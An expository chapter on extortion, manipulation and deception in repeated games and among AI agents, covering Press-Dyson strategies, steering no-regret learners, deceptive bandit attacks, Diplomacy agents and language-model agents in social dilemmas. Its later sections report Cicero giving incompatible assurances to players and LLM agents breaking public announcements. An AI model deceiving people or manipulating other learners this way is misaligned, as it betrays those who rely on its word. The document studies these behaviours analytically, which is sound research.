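Splitting is better for Hussein when s, the probability that Corrigan steals, is greater than 1/(1 + r), where r is the probability that Corrigan then pays him. If Hussein thought there was an even chance of payment, he should split as long as he was more than two-thirds sure that Corrigan would steal. If he was certain that Corrigan would steal, even a tiny chance of payment was enough. Corrigan therefore didn't need Hussein to trust his promise much, as long as he sounded determined to steal. The promise may also have been more believable because he made it on camera, in front of a large audience.

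By the usual standard, Hussein had little reason to believe the offer, since a man who planned to keep the whole jackpot would have said the same things. But he had nothing to lose by accepting it, because if the other player stole, Hussein would get nothing whether he split or stole. The same tactic would fail in Aumann's game. If Calliope announced that she was going after rabbits and asked Artemis to hunt stag anyway, Artemis would have to give up 7 in return for a promise of compensation.

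Once Corrigan expected Hussein to split, he could have stolen the money and kept his word by handing over half. He split instead, so the programme paid Hussein directly and nobody had to rely on the offer. This was a risk, because Hussein could have ignored him and taken everything. Corrigan would then have won nothing, the same as if both had stolen.

Whether the deception harmed Hussein depends on which alternative his outcome is compared with. If he had known that Corrigan would split, he could have stolen the full £13,600, so his false belief cost him £6,800. If both men had stolen, he would have won nothing. One episode isn't enough to establish that the announcement changed his mind, since more than half of all contestants split anyway.

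The tactic would also become less effective if others copied it. Once contestants suspected that opponents who said they would steal actually planned to split, s would fall and stealing would become attractive again. If the imitators stole and kept the money, r would fall instead, and their opponents would have no financial reason to prefer splitting.

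## Extortion and steering of opponents who adapt

Corrigan had one conversation to pressure Hussein. In a repeated game, a player can apply pressure without talking, by choosing a rule for rewarding cooperation and keeping to it. The other player then learns by trial and error which moves give him the highest payoff.

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that such a rule can claim most of the gains from cooperation. As before, their prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator, but a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. The players repeat the game indefinitely and care about their average scores. Each can guarantee a safe payoff of 1 by always defecting.

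### Three times his gain

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The table gives the four probabilities for one of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies. The "surplus" columns show how much each player got above 1 in the previous round.

| Previous round | Chance that she cooperates next | Change from what she just did | Her surplus | His surplus |
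|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| Only she cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Only he cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and subtracts what she has just done from her chance of cooperating next. In every row, the result is her surplus minus three times his, divided by 26. In the second row, for example, −1 − 3 × 4 = −13. Over a long game the third column has to average zero, because otherwise her rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling forever. Her average surplus must therefore be three times his. If $s_X$ is her average score and $s_Y$ is his,

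$$s_X-1=3\,(s_Y-1).$$

This argument holds however he plays, so she gets three times his surplus even if he remembers the whole history of the game or changes his strategy every round. Press and Dyson proved the result using the determinant of a matrix, so game theorists call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

Her opponent controls only the size of the surplus:

| His strategy | Her average score | His average score |
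|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate half the time at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 |

If he always cooperates, which gives him his highest payoff, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She takes no long-run risk by sometimes cooperating, so her vulnerability is 0. The two players' payoffs add up to at least 2 in every round, and the rule keeps both averages on the same side of 1, so neither average can fall below 1.

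If she instead chooses an extortion factor of 1, she can play tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and both players can get 3. As the factor rises, the most she can get approaches 4.33, but the most he can get falls towards 1, leaving him hardly any reason to cooperate.

Other strategies of this kind fix the opponent's average score at any level from 1 to 3. If her four probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, he averages 2 whatever he does. Press and Dyson pointed out that she could train him by slowly raising or lowering his score according to some arbitrary feature of his recent moves. She can't fix her own score, but two players who both know the method could agree to set each other's at 3, and neither could then gain by defecting.

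### Whether to give in

Press and Dyson distinguished two kinds of opponent. The first simply adjusts his strategy to raise his own score. They simulated this kind against an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. In every run the opponent ended up cooperating fully, with the extortioner scoring 3.94 and the opponent 1.59, but Press and Dyson didn't prove that this always happens.

The other kind of opponent realises that she might change her strategy in response to his. He is then in an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He may refuse to cooperate, hoping she will lower her demand. With a factor of 3, she loses three times as much as he does when he refuses. But if she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", his refusal will not change her demand.

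Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested how people respond. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what their opponent was or how long the game would last. Some faced an extortionate program with a factor of 3 or 1.5. Others faced a generous program, which instead enforces a shortfall for itself of 3 or 1.5 times the student's whenever the scores fall short of 3. Against either kind of program, a student's most profitable strategy was to cooperate fully.

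| | Against extortion | Against generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which students cooperated | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students who cooperated in all of the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Program's earnings per round, factor 3 | €0.192 | €0.237 |
| Program's earnings per round, factor 1.5 | €0.208 | €0.235 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. A student who cooperated 10 percent less often with the stronger extortionate program reduced the program's earnings by €0.029 per round and their own by €0.011. More than half the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

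Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the test with 256 students and the two stronger programs. They varied the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students knew, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 over 500 rounds and the generous one 2.26, but the two did about equally well over 60 rounds. When students didn't know, the generous program did better at both lengths.

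These results fit Press and Dyson's distinction quite well. It makes sense to punish someone who might relent, but punishing a program that can't relent only costs money. The students also needed time to learn this, which would explain why knowing about the computer didn't give extortion an advantage over 60 rounds. They may also have minded unfair treatment less when it came from a machine.

People also try extortion themselves. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that their subjects succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, the attempts made cooperation break down. The title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* indicates that the outcome also depends on what the extortioner is paid for.

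An opponent can also protect himself by fixing a strategy of his own. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner who wants the highest score does best to offer an equal split. The generous strategies are one example. Suppose he uses the stronger generous program from the experiments. His rule requires that $3-s_Y=3(3-s_X)$, while hers fixes the ratio of the two surpluses. Together the two equations determine both scores:

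| Her extortion factor | Her average score | His average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

If she adapts and he doesn't, she will lower her factor to 1 and both will get 3. If neither adapts and her factor stays at 3, he gets 1.50, less than the 1.91 he would get by giving in. So his generosity protects him only if she responds to her own losses.

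Chen and Fu also found that extortion can backfire under other payoffs. If the pair earns less in total when only one player cooperates than when both defect, an extortioner can end up with less than her opponent and less than her safe payoff.

### When extortioners meet

An extortioner never cooperates after a round in which both players defected, so once two extortioners have both defected, they defect forever and get 1 each. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) explained why this stops extortion from lasting in a population where successful strategies spread. If everyone else is an extortioner with a factor of 3, a newcomer who always cooperates scores 1.91 while the others score 1, even though each extortioner beats him in their own match.

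Adami and Hintze found that players who use zero-determinant strategies on outsiders could cooperate with each other if they had some mark by which to recognise their own kind. In one example, these players then drive out players who always defect, as long as they start with more than 20 percent of the population. But using the mark reveals it to others, who can copy it and receive the same cooperation, so Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived.

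Generous strategies last much longer than extortionate ones. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing well. Populations that started with extortion and could adopt only zero-determinant strategies moved towards generous ones. When any memory-one strategy could appear, populations that weren't very small spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as they would have by chance.

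Extortion has a better chance of taking hold when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it. According to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), it can take hold in the population that evolves more slowly, because the faster population adapts to the slower one's demands before those demands can change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that learning agents trained with a method called M-FOS also discovered extortion, without being taught it.

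### Learning without regret

Many learning algorithms judge their actions by a simpler test than long-run score. After n rounds, a learner's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned and what it actually earned, averaged over the rounds. If $u_i(a)$ is the payoff from action a in round i, and $a_i$ is the action it took, then

$$\text{regret}=\frac1n\left(\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(a)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i(a_i)\right).$$

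A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews the main ones. They all have to randomise, because an opponent who could predict each action exactly could set its payoff to zero. A common method, exponential weights, makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its total payoff so far. With three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected regret after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.02 per round.

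In a zero-sum game, this is enough to secure the value v in the long run. The frequencies of the opponent's actions over the whole game form a mixed strategy, and the learner's best reply to any mixed strategy earns at least v on average. At least one of the learner's actions would therefore have averaged v or more if the learner had used it in every round. A learner with regret r must have averaged at least v − r, and r goes to zero. Even an opponent who knows the algorithm and calculates its probabilities before every round can't hold the learner below v for long.

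By the same reasoning, the learner is guaranteed its safe payoff in a mixed-motive game, but it may get no more. Regret is measured against the opponent's recorded moves, as if the opponent would have made them whatever the learner did. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always looks better by this measure, so a no-regret learner soon defects almost every time. An extortioner then can't get more than about 1 from it, but the learner also gets only about 1 against a tit-for-tat player who would have rewarded steady cooperation with 3.

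### Steering a learner

If one player always uses the same strategy, a no-regret learner learns to play its best reply. A leader who knows the learner's payoffs can therefore get her Stackelberg value, the most she could get by committing to one strategy. Sometimes she can get more by changing her strategy partway through. Hartline gives an example, following work by Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019). The leader chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first. The 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

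| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but she can't achieve this by committing to a strategy. Suppose she commits to playing Up with probability p.

| Probability of Up | Learner's best reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Mid | −2 |
| Between 1/2 and about 0.91 | Right | 2 − 4p, which is below 0 |
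| Above about 0.91 | Left | 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose the two play 1,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The leader plays Up for the first 500 rounds and Down for the last 500.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
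| 1 to 500 | Up | Left | 0 | 0.1 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501 to 550 | Down | Left | 0 | −1 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551 to 1,000 | Down | Right | 2 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

From round 501 onwards, Mid is the best reply, but it lost so much in the first half that its total doesn't catch up with Right's until the last round. The leader gets 900 in total, or 0.9 per round. If the 0.1 were smaller, the learner would switch to Right sooner and the leader would average closer to 1. Exponential weights shifts between actions more gradually, but the plan works on it too, as it does on any "mean-based" algorithm, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose past total is well behind the best.

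Hartline calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, a leader can keep getting more than her Stackelberg value by an amount that doesn't shrink with time. This definition measures only the leader's gain, not the learner's loss, which is small in the example. The learner finishes with a total of 0, its safe payoff, and its regret is also 0. If the leader had committed to Up, the learner would have earned only 0.1 per round.

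In other games the learner loses a great deal. Hartline describes a result by Braverman and colleagues (2018) that a seller who deals repeatedly with a buyer using a mean-based algorithm can take the buyer's entire surplus. Suppose, for illustration, that the good is worth $6 or $10 to the buyer in each round, with equal probability. A seller limited to one fixed price does best to charge $6, which leaves the buyer an average surplus of $2. A seller who steers the algorithm can raise her average revenue from $6 to nearly $8. The buyer, like the learner in the three-action game, then ends up with almost exactly its safe payoff, which is 0, but here that is nearly $2 per round less than it would get if the seller charged the best fixed price.

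### Separate accounts for each action

Swap regret is a stricter test that detects the learner's mistake in the three-action game. For each action, it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with one other action every time it played it. The learner played Right 450 times, always against Down. Mid would have earned 1 more each time, so the learner's swap regret is 0.45 per round, although its ordinary regret is 0.

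The plan doesn't work against a learner that keeps its swap regret low. When this learner switches to Right, it evaluates the rounds in which it plays Right separately from earlier ones. The leader plays only Down in those rounds, so Mid looks better at once, and its earlier losses don't count against it. The learner moves to Mid, and the leader gets −2.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that this works in general by sorting the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the frequencies of the leader's actions form a mixed strategy, and low swap regret means that b was nearly a best reply to it. The leader could have committed to that strategy from the start and received b in reply, so she can't have averaged much more than her Stackelberg value in those rounds. The same is true for each of the learner's other actions, and so for the whole game.

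Blum and Mansour (2007) showed how to build such a learner by running a separate no-regret algorithm for each action and combining their outputs. The extra protection slows learning, especially when there are many actions.

The protection still allows the leader her Stackelberg value, which can be bad for the learner. In Chicken, a driver who always goes straight will teach such a learner to swerve, and she gets 4 while it gets 2. The protection can also take a long time to work if the learner has little at stake. In another of Hartline's examples, the leader gets 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left, the learner gets a tiny ε if it answers Up with Right, and all other payoffs are 0. The leader's Stackelberg value is 0. But if ε is 0.001 and the leader always plays Up, the learner could choose Left every time with a swap regret of only 0.001 per round, and the leader would get 1 per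 round.

Low swap regret isn't enough in games where a player has private information, such as the buyer who alone knows what the good is worth, or in games with several moves in sequence. Hartline cites Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025) for the stronger conditions these games require.

### What the leader has to know

The leader in these examples knows the learner's payoffs. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that without that knowledge, she can't always get even her Stackelberg value. It constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret learner keeps her below her Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. The learner can make some small mistakes without losing its no-regret guarantee, and it can use them to hide its payoffs.

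A learner with a predictable rule has a harder time hiding its payoffs, because the way it adapts reveals them. Zhang and colleagues gave two examples. In one, the learner has only two actions and always adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff. In the other, the leader knows the learner's step size and which of a standard family of algorithms it uses. In both cases, the leader can use a small part of the game to learn the learner's payoffs, then commit to a strategy and get close to her Stackelberg value.

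A leader who knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact algorithm may still be unable to find her best plan. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of moves in every game. The result covers a broad class of mean-based learners and holds even if the leader randomises.

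This gives the learner little protection, because it applies only to finding the best possible plan in the hardest games. Hartline's leader needed only one switch from Up to Down. In zero-sum games, planning is easy, because the leader can come close to the best possible result by always choosing the best reply to the learner's current probabilities. But she gains little, since she can't beat the value of the game by more than the learner's regret.

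### Leaks from experiments

Some learners see only the payoff of the action they took, so they have to experiment. A typical method is to change the current action by a small random step, observe the payoff and adjust. Over many rounds, the learner finds which direction raises its payoff. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda showed in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) that an opponent with even noisy information about these random steps can bias the learner's estimate of that direction.

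In each round, the deceiver adds to her own action a copy of the step she thinks the victim is taking. She doesn't tamper with the victim's measurements. Suppose both players share a resource that costs more when it is crowded. Whenever the victim tries using a little more, the deceiver does too. The victim sees its costs rise, blames the whole rise on its own increase, and concludes that it should use less, which leaves more for the deceiver.

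Let J be the victim's cost, x the victim's action and y the deceiver's, and let m be the share of the victim's step that she copies on average. The victim tries to measure how J changes with x, but on average what it measures is close to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}+m\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial y}.$$

The second term doesn't disappear as the victim takes smaller steps or collects more data. If m isn't too large, both players settle near a new steady state that Tang and colleagues call a deceptive equilibrium.

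In the paper's numerical example, two players divide their demand between two shared resources. The deceiver observes the victim's step only 75 percent of the time, with some noise, and copies 60 percent of it on average.

| | Victim's demand | Deceiver's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Without deception | 0.67 and 2.00 | 2.67 and 1.00 |
| With deception | 0.48 and 1.44 | 2.76 and 1.26 |

The deception lowers the deceiver's cost by about 1.15 and raises the victim's by about 0.77. It works only if the deceiver's actions affect the victim's costs, since otherwise copying the steps changes nothing that the victim measures. The deceiver's own costs must also depend on the victim's actions, or she gains nothing by influencing them. A deceiver who copies more of each step can shift the outcome further, but she makes the learning less stable.

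Here the deceiver learns which action the victim has drawn, much as the seeker learned something about the hider's box. The hider randomised to be unpredictable and this victim randomises to learn, but both need to keep the draw secret until the round is over. A leak that comes one round late is harmless, because the deceiver can copy only an old step unrelated to the current one. The victim can also draw a new step after the leak, or secretly toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the leaked one. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, each of these measures brought the players back close to the original equilibrium.

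## Diplomacy and bargaining among AI agents

The learning algorithms in the previous section each faced a single opponent. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe, and none of them makes much progress without help from a rival. AI researchers use the game to study how an agent can cooperate with players who may betray it.

Each player runs a country and starts with three or four of the map's 34 supply centres. Between turns the players negotiate in private, but nothing they say binds them. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. When a game ends in a draw, a common scoring rule divides the points according to the squares of the players' holdings, so a player with $C_i$ centres gets the share

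$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

The shares always add up to 100 percent, so the seven players can't all gain at once. But any two of them can gain together if a third pays for it. Suppose France and Germany attack England and take two centres each:

| | Centres before | Share before | Centres after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6 | 20.9% | 8 | 32.7% |
| Germany | 6 | 20.9% | 8 | 32.7% |
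| England | 6 | 20.9% | 2 | 2.0% |
| Each of the other four | 4 | 9.3% | 4 | 8.2% |

France and Germany can also disagree about which of them should take a province. One unit usually can't dislodge a defender of equal strength, so one country has to attack while the other supports it with an order that matches the attack exactly. If taking the province is worth 2 to the attacker and 1 to the supporter, and a mismatch is worth nothing to either, they are playing the mixed game that Holmes and Moriarty played over Canterbury and Dover.

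The other six players could combine to destroy France whatever it did, so the payoff it can guarantee itself by playing safe is close to 0.

### What self-play could not teach

An agent that learns by self-play competes against copies of itself and keeps the strategies that work. In principle, this is enough in a two-player zero-sum game, because every equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, even if the opponent has learned a strategy from a different equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies in other games generally aren't interchangeable. If Holmes has learned to meet at Canterbury and Moriarty has learned to meet at Dover, each is playing his part in an equilibrium, but both get nothing.

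*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested self-play on both kinds of game. Its agent, DORA, learned without seeing any human games. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they can communicate only through their moves.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, the harder side. It averaged 87 percent overall, or 78 percent after an adjustment for luck.

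Even here DORA only approximated a maximin strategy. An exact one would have earned at least half the points on average across the two sides, whatever the opponent did. A program the researchers trained specifically to beat DORA won about 86 percent of the time against DORA's best version.

In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one agent against six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents should score about 14.3 percent, a seventh of the points. SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2021) built from human games, had ranked in the top 2 percent of human players on a popular Diplomacy website.

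| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA's 11.0 percent probably doesn't just reflect weaker play than SearchBot's, because SearchBot did far worse when it was the outsider. The two DORA runs are stronger evidence, because they used the same method with different random starting points, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues inferred that each run had settled on its own equilibrium. They didn't identify the conventions involved, but one population might, for example, always attack a province from the north and another from the south. A newcomer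 who supports the wrong attack would then contribute nothing.

More computing power wouldn't solve this problem, because self-play has no way of finding out which conventions other people use. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore trained an agent to seek points while staying close to human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose action a, Q(a) the agent's estimate of what that action is worth, and λ the weight it gives to human habits. It then chooses a with a probability proportional to

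$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The agent departs from human convention when it has enough to gain. Suppose people attack from the north nine times as often as from the south. If both attacks are equally good, the agent also attacks from the north nine times as often. If the southern attack is worth 0.1 more, the agent chooses it 23 percent of the time when λ is 0.1, and almost always when λ is 0.01.

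The new agent, Diplodocus, assumed that its opponents differed in how closely they followed human habits, measured by λ, and used a low λ itself. It competed in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, where each game had one AI agent and six people, all anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games.

### Agreements that don't fit together

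Diplodocus could learn conventions from a large record of human games. Two companies that train negotiating agents separately may have no such record in common, and each may prefer a different convention.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a draft from 2021, compare this to Schelling's example of a house sale. A board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000, and can't meet again for months. Buyers usually hide their limits, but this agent gains by revealing the limit, because the seller then knows the agent can't pay more. But if the seller has already committed to a price of $19,000, there will be no sale. A trained AI agent can have a similar commitment even if its developers didn't think of it as one.

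The researchers used a repeated game in which two agents each choose B or S. The first agent's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Second agent chooses B | Second agent chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each of three outcomes can be defended on a reasonable principle. If both players choose B, their total payoff is highest, at 5. If both choose S, their payoffs are equal. If they alternate between B and S, their payoffs average 3 and 1.5. The product of these averages is higher than the product of the payoffs from either fixed choice, and the Nash bargaining solution from economics selects the outcome with the highest product.

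One training method, LOLA, lets an agent account for how its own changes will affect the other's learning. Agents that had trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34. When the researchers paired agents from separate training runs, the averages fell to 1.30 and 0.70. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious agreement, LOLA agents from separate runs still cooperated.

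With another method, the researchers could choose the principle. Each agent followed an agreed course and punished departures from it, much like tit-for-tat.

| What the two agents aimed for | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both the highest total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both the highest total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both equality, trained together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
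| One the highest total, the other equality | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each agent in the last row kept choosing the action that its own idea of a fair agreement required, and neither was trying to exploit the other.

An obvious remedy is to make agents flexible. In the draft's simple protocol, each agent announces which principles it will accept, and the pair draws at random from those that both accept. Suppose the first agent can either insist on the highest total or accept both principles, and the second can either insist on equality or accept both:

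| | Second agent accepts both | Second agent insists on equality |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on the highest total | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken. The first agent's payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of two drivers, and the second agent's are half as large. As in that example, a developer gains by releasing an inflexible agent if the other developer learns of it in time to respond. But if both release inflexible agents before either can react, both get nothing.

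*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between robustness and exploitability. The flexible agent is exploitable only in the narrow sense that it risks getting the worse of two agreements. It can't be pushed below its safe payoff, which is 2 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The inflexible agent is more vulnerable in this protocol because it risks getting no agreement at all.

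The published paper also includes a game in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. The less favoured agent sometimes took a coin for itself to even out the payoffs, and its partner treated this as cheating and punished it. A modified agent first checked whether its partner was following a different principle of fairness and, if so, revised its own before considering punishment. With this change, coordination in the simpler B-or-S game failed only when the two agents had no acceptable principle in common.

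The check relies on each agent knowing the other's payoffs. Negotiators often hide their payoffs, and a selfish negotiator could present a demand as a principle.

### Cicero's plans and messages

Players in ordinary Diplomacy can try to settle such differences by talking. In November 2022 Meta announced Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, including its private conversations.

As Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) explains, the system combined a planner with a language model that had learned from more than 40,000 human games. On each turn Cicero worked in four steps:

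1. It predicted every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It refined those predictions by planning, then settled on intended moves for itself and for the player it was addressing.
3. It generated several possible messages that fitted those intentions.
4. It discarded messages that were nonsensical, strategically harmful or inconsistent with the plan.

If Cicero was playing France and its plan included England supporting a French move into Burgundy, the language model would generate a message asking England for that support. The researchers made this possible by labelling the messages in the human games with the corresponding moves.

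The planner also protected Cicero from false claims of agreement. Suppose an opponent writes that he is glad France has agreed to move its unit out of Paris, when France has agreed to nothing. In human games, people write such messages after a real agreement, and the unit then usually moves. An agent playing France that only imitates people may leave Paris undefended. Cicero used an earlier version of the method behind Diplodocus, which favours actions that people would choose but gives more weight to those with a higher expected payoff. It would therefore not choose a bad enough move, even if the conversation made that move look normal.

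Meta's Fundamental AI Research Diplomacy Team (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that the AI agent Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged more than twice the human players' score and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Cicero played against 82 people who didn't know it was an AI, and only one voiced a suspicion, after a game had ended.

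These results show that Cicero was a strong player, but not how much of its success came from talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examined that question using about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, but the researchers found it poor at both persuasion and deception and attributed its success mainly to tactics. Meta had reported that people often preferred Cicero to other humans as an ally. Both findings could be true, since a player may want a strong ally even if that ally isn't persuasive.

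### How honest was Cicero?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to, because it generated its messages from the moves it intended at that moment. An agent that imitates human messages will learn to lie, since Diplomacy players who plan to attack Belgium sometimes promise not to.

Cicero could describe its plan accurately in a message and still break a promise by the time the units moved, because it recalculated the plan throughout the turn and then played the latest version. It could also mislead by omission, because its filters removed messages that would harm its position, and a player planning an attack has little to gain from mentioning it. Sometimes the language model made mistakes. In one game Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then contradicted itself.

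Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in the survey *AI deception*, argued that Cicero had gone much further than this. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help defend the same waters, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues called this premeditated deception. A change of mind can't easily explain it, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England.

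The messages show that Cicero gave two players incompatible assurances and that England had reason to rely on a false one, but they don't show what Cicero was planning when it generated each message. Finding out would require comparing each message with the plan recorded at the same moment. If the plan already included the attack, the method for keeping messages truthful had failed. If the plan had changed and then changed back, every message might have passed Meta's test.

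The distinction is of little use to England. To decide whether to leave a coast undefended, England needs to know what France will do next, and whether France was sincere when it wrote is only indirect evidence of that.

### Language models that announce their moves

Later experiments have recorded plans, messages and actions separately. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play ten rounds of six games. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6, and ran 20 trials of each of 126 combinations of models, games and positions.

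In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan, including what it intended to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then made public announcements in turn. After reading all of them, each agent chose its action in private. At the end of the round, the agents saw everyone's actions and payoffs, and each rated how far it trusted the others.

When all five agents used the same model, the share of broken announcements depended heavily on the game:

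| Model | A game with few broken announcements | A game with many |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 96.7%, when diners split a bill |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2%, when overfishing can ruin a shared lake | 98.6%, when a bar is fun only if fewer than half attend |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 0.0%, when everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 61.9%, when one volunteer must pay or everyone loses |

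A broken announcement doesn't have to hurt anybody. In the game about the restaurant bill, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal and all five share the cost. The payoffs that Shi and colleagues report fit a simple rule. If k agents order the expensive meal, then

$$\text{cheap: } 3-1.2k,\qquad \text{expensive: } 8-1.2k .$$

Each agent gains 3.8 by switching to the expensive meal, whatever the others do, but each gets 3 if all five order the cheap meal and only 2 if all five order the expensive one. Both the GPT and the Llama agents broke nearly all their announcements. The GPT agents averaged 2.00 because they promised to order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. Everyone was better off in the Llama group, which averaged 2.99, because its agents ordered the cheap meal after announcing the expensive one.

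The results were quite different when the researchers put one agent among four of another model:

| One agent, announcing first | Four others | Average of the one agent | Average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 2 by always ordering the expensive meal, but Llama earned well below that. If the other four always ordered the expensive meal, both averages in the first row imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31 percent of rounds, and both in the second row imply about 52 percent. Each cheap order lowered Llama's payoff by 3.8 and raised each of the others' by 1.2.

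Shi and colleagues measured the payoff gap but inferred its cause. They suggest that Llama treated announcements as commitments while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. Llama did order the cheap meal when the others announced that they would. But when playing with other Llama agents, it received four announcements of the expensive meal and still ordered the cheap one. Llama may simply have been more inclined to cooperate in this game, whatever the announcements were. Replacing the other agents' announcements while keeping everything else the same would help separate these explanations.

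The gap was also specific to certain games. It was at most 0.45 in a game about contributing to a shared fund, and below 0.40 in the games about effort, volunteering and the bar. Sharing a bill is unusual because one agent's restraint transfers money directly to the others.

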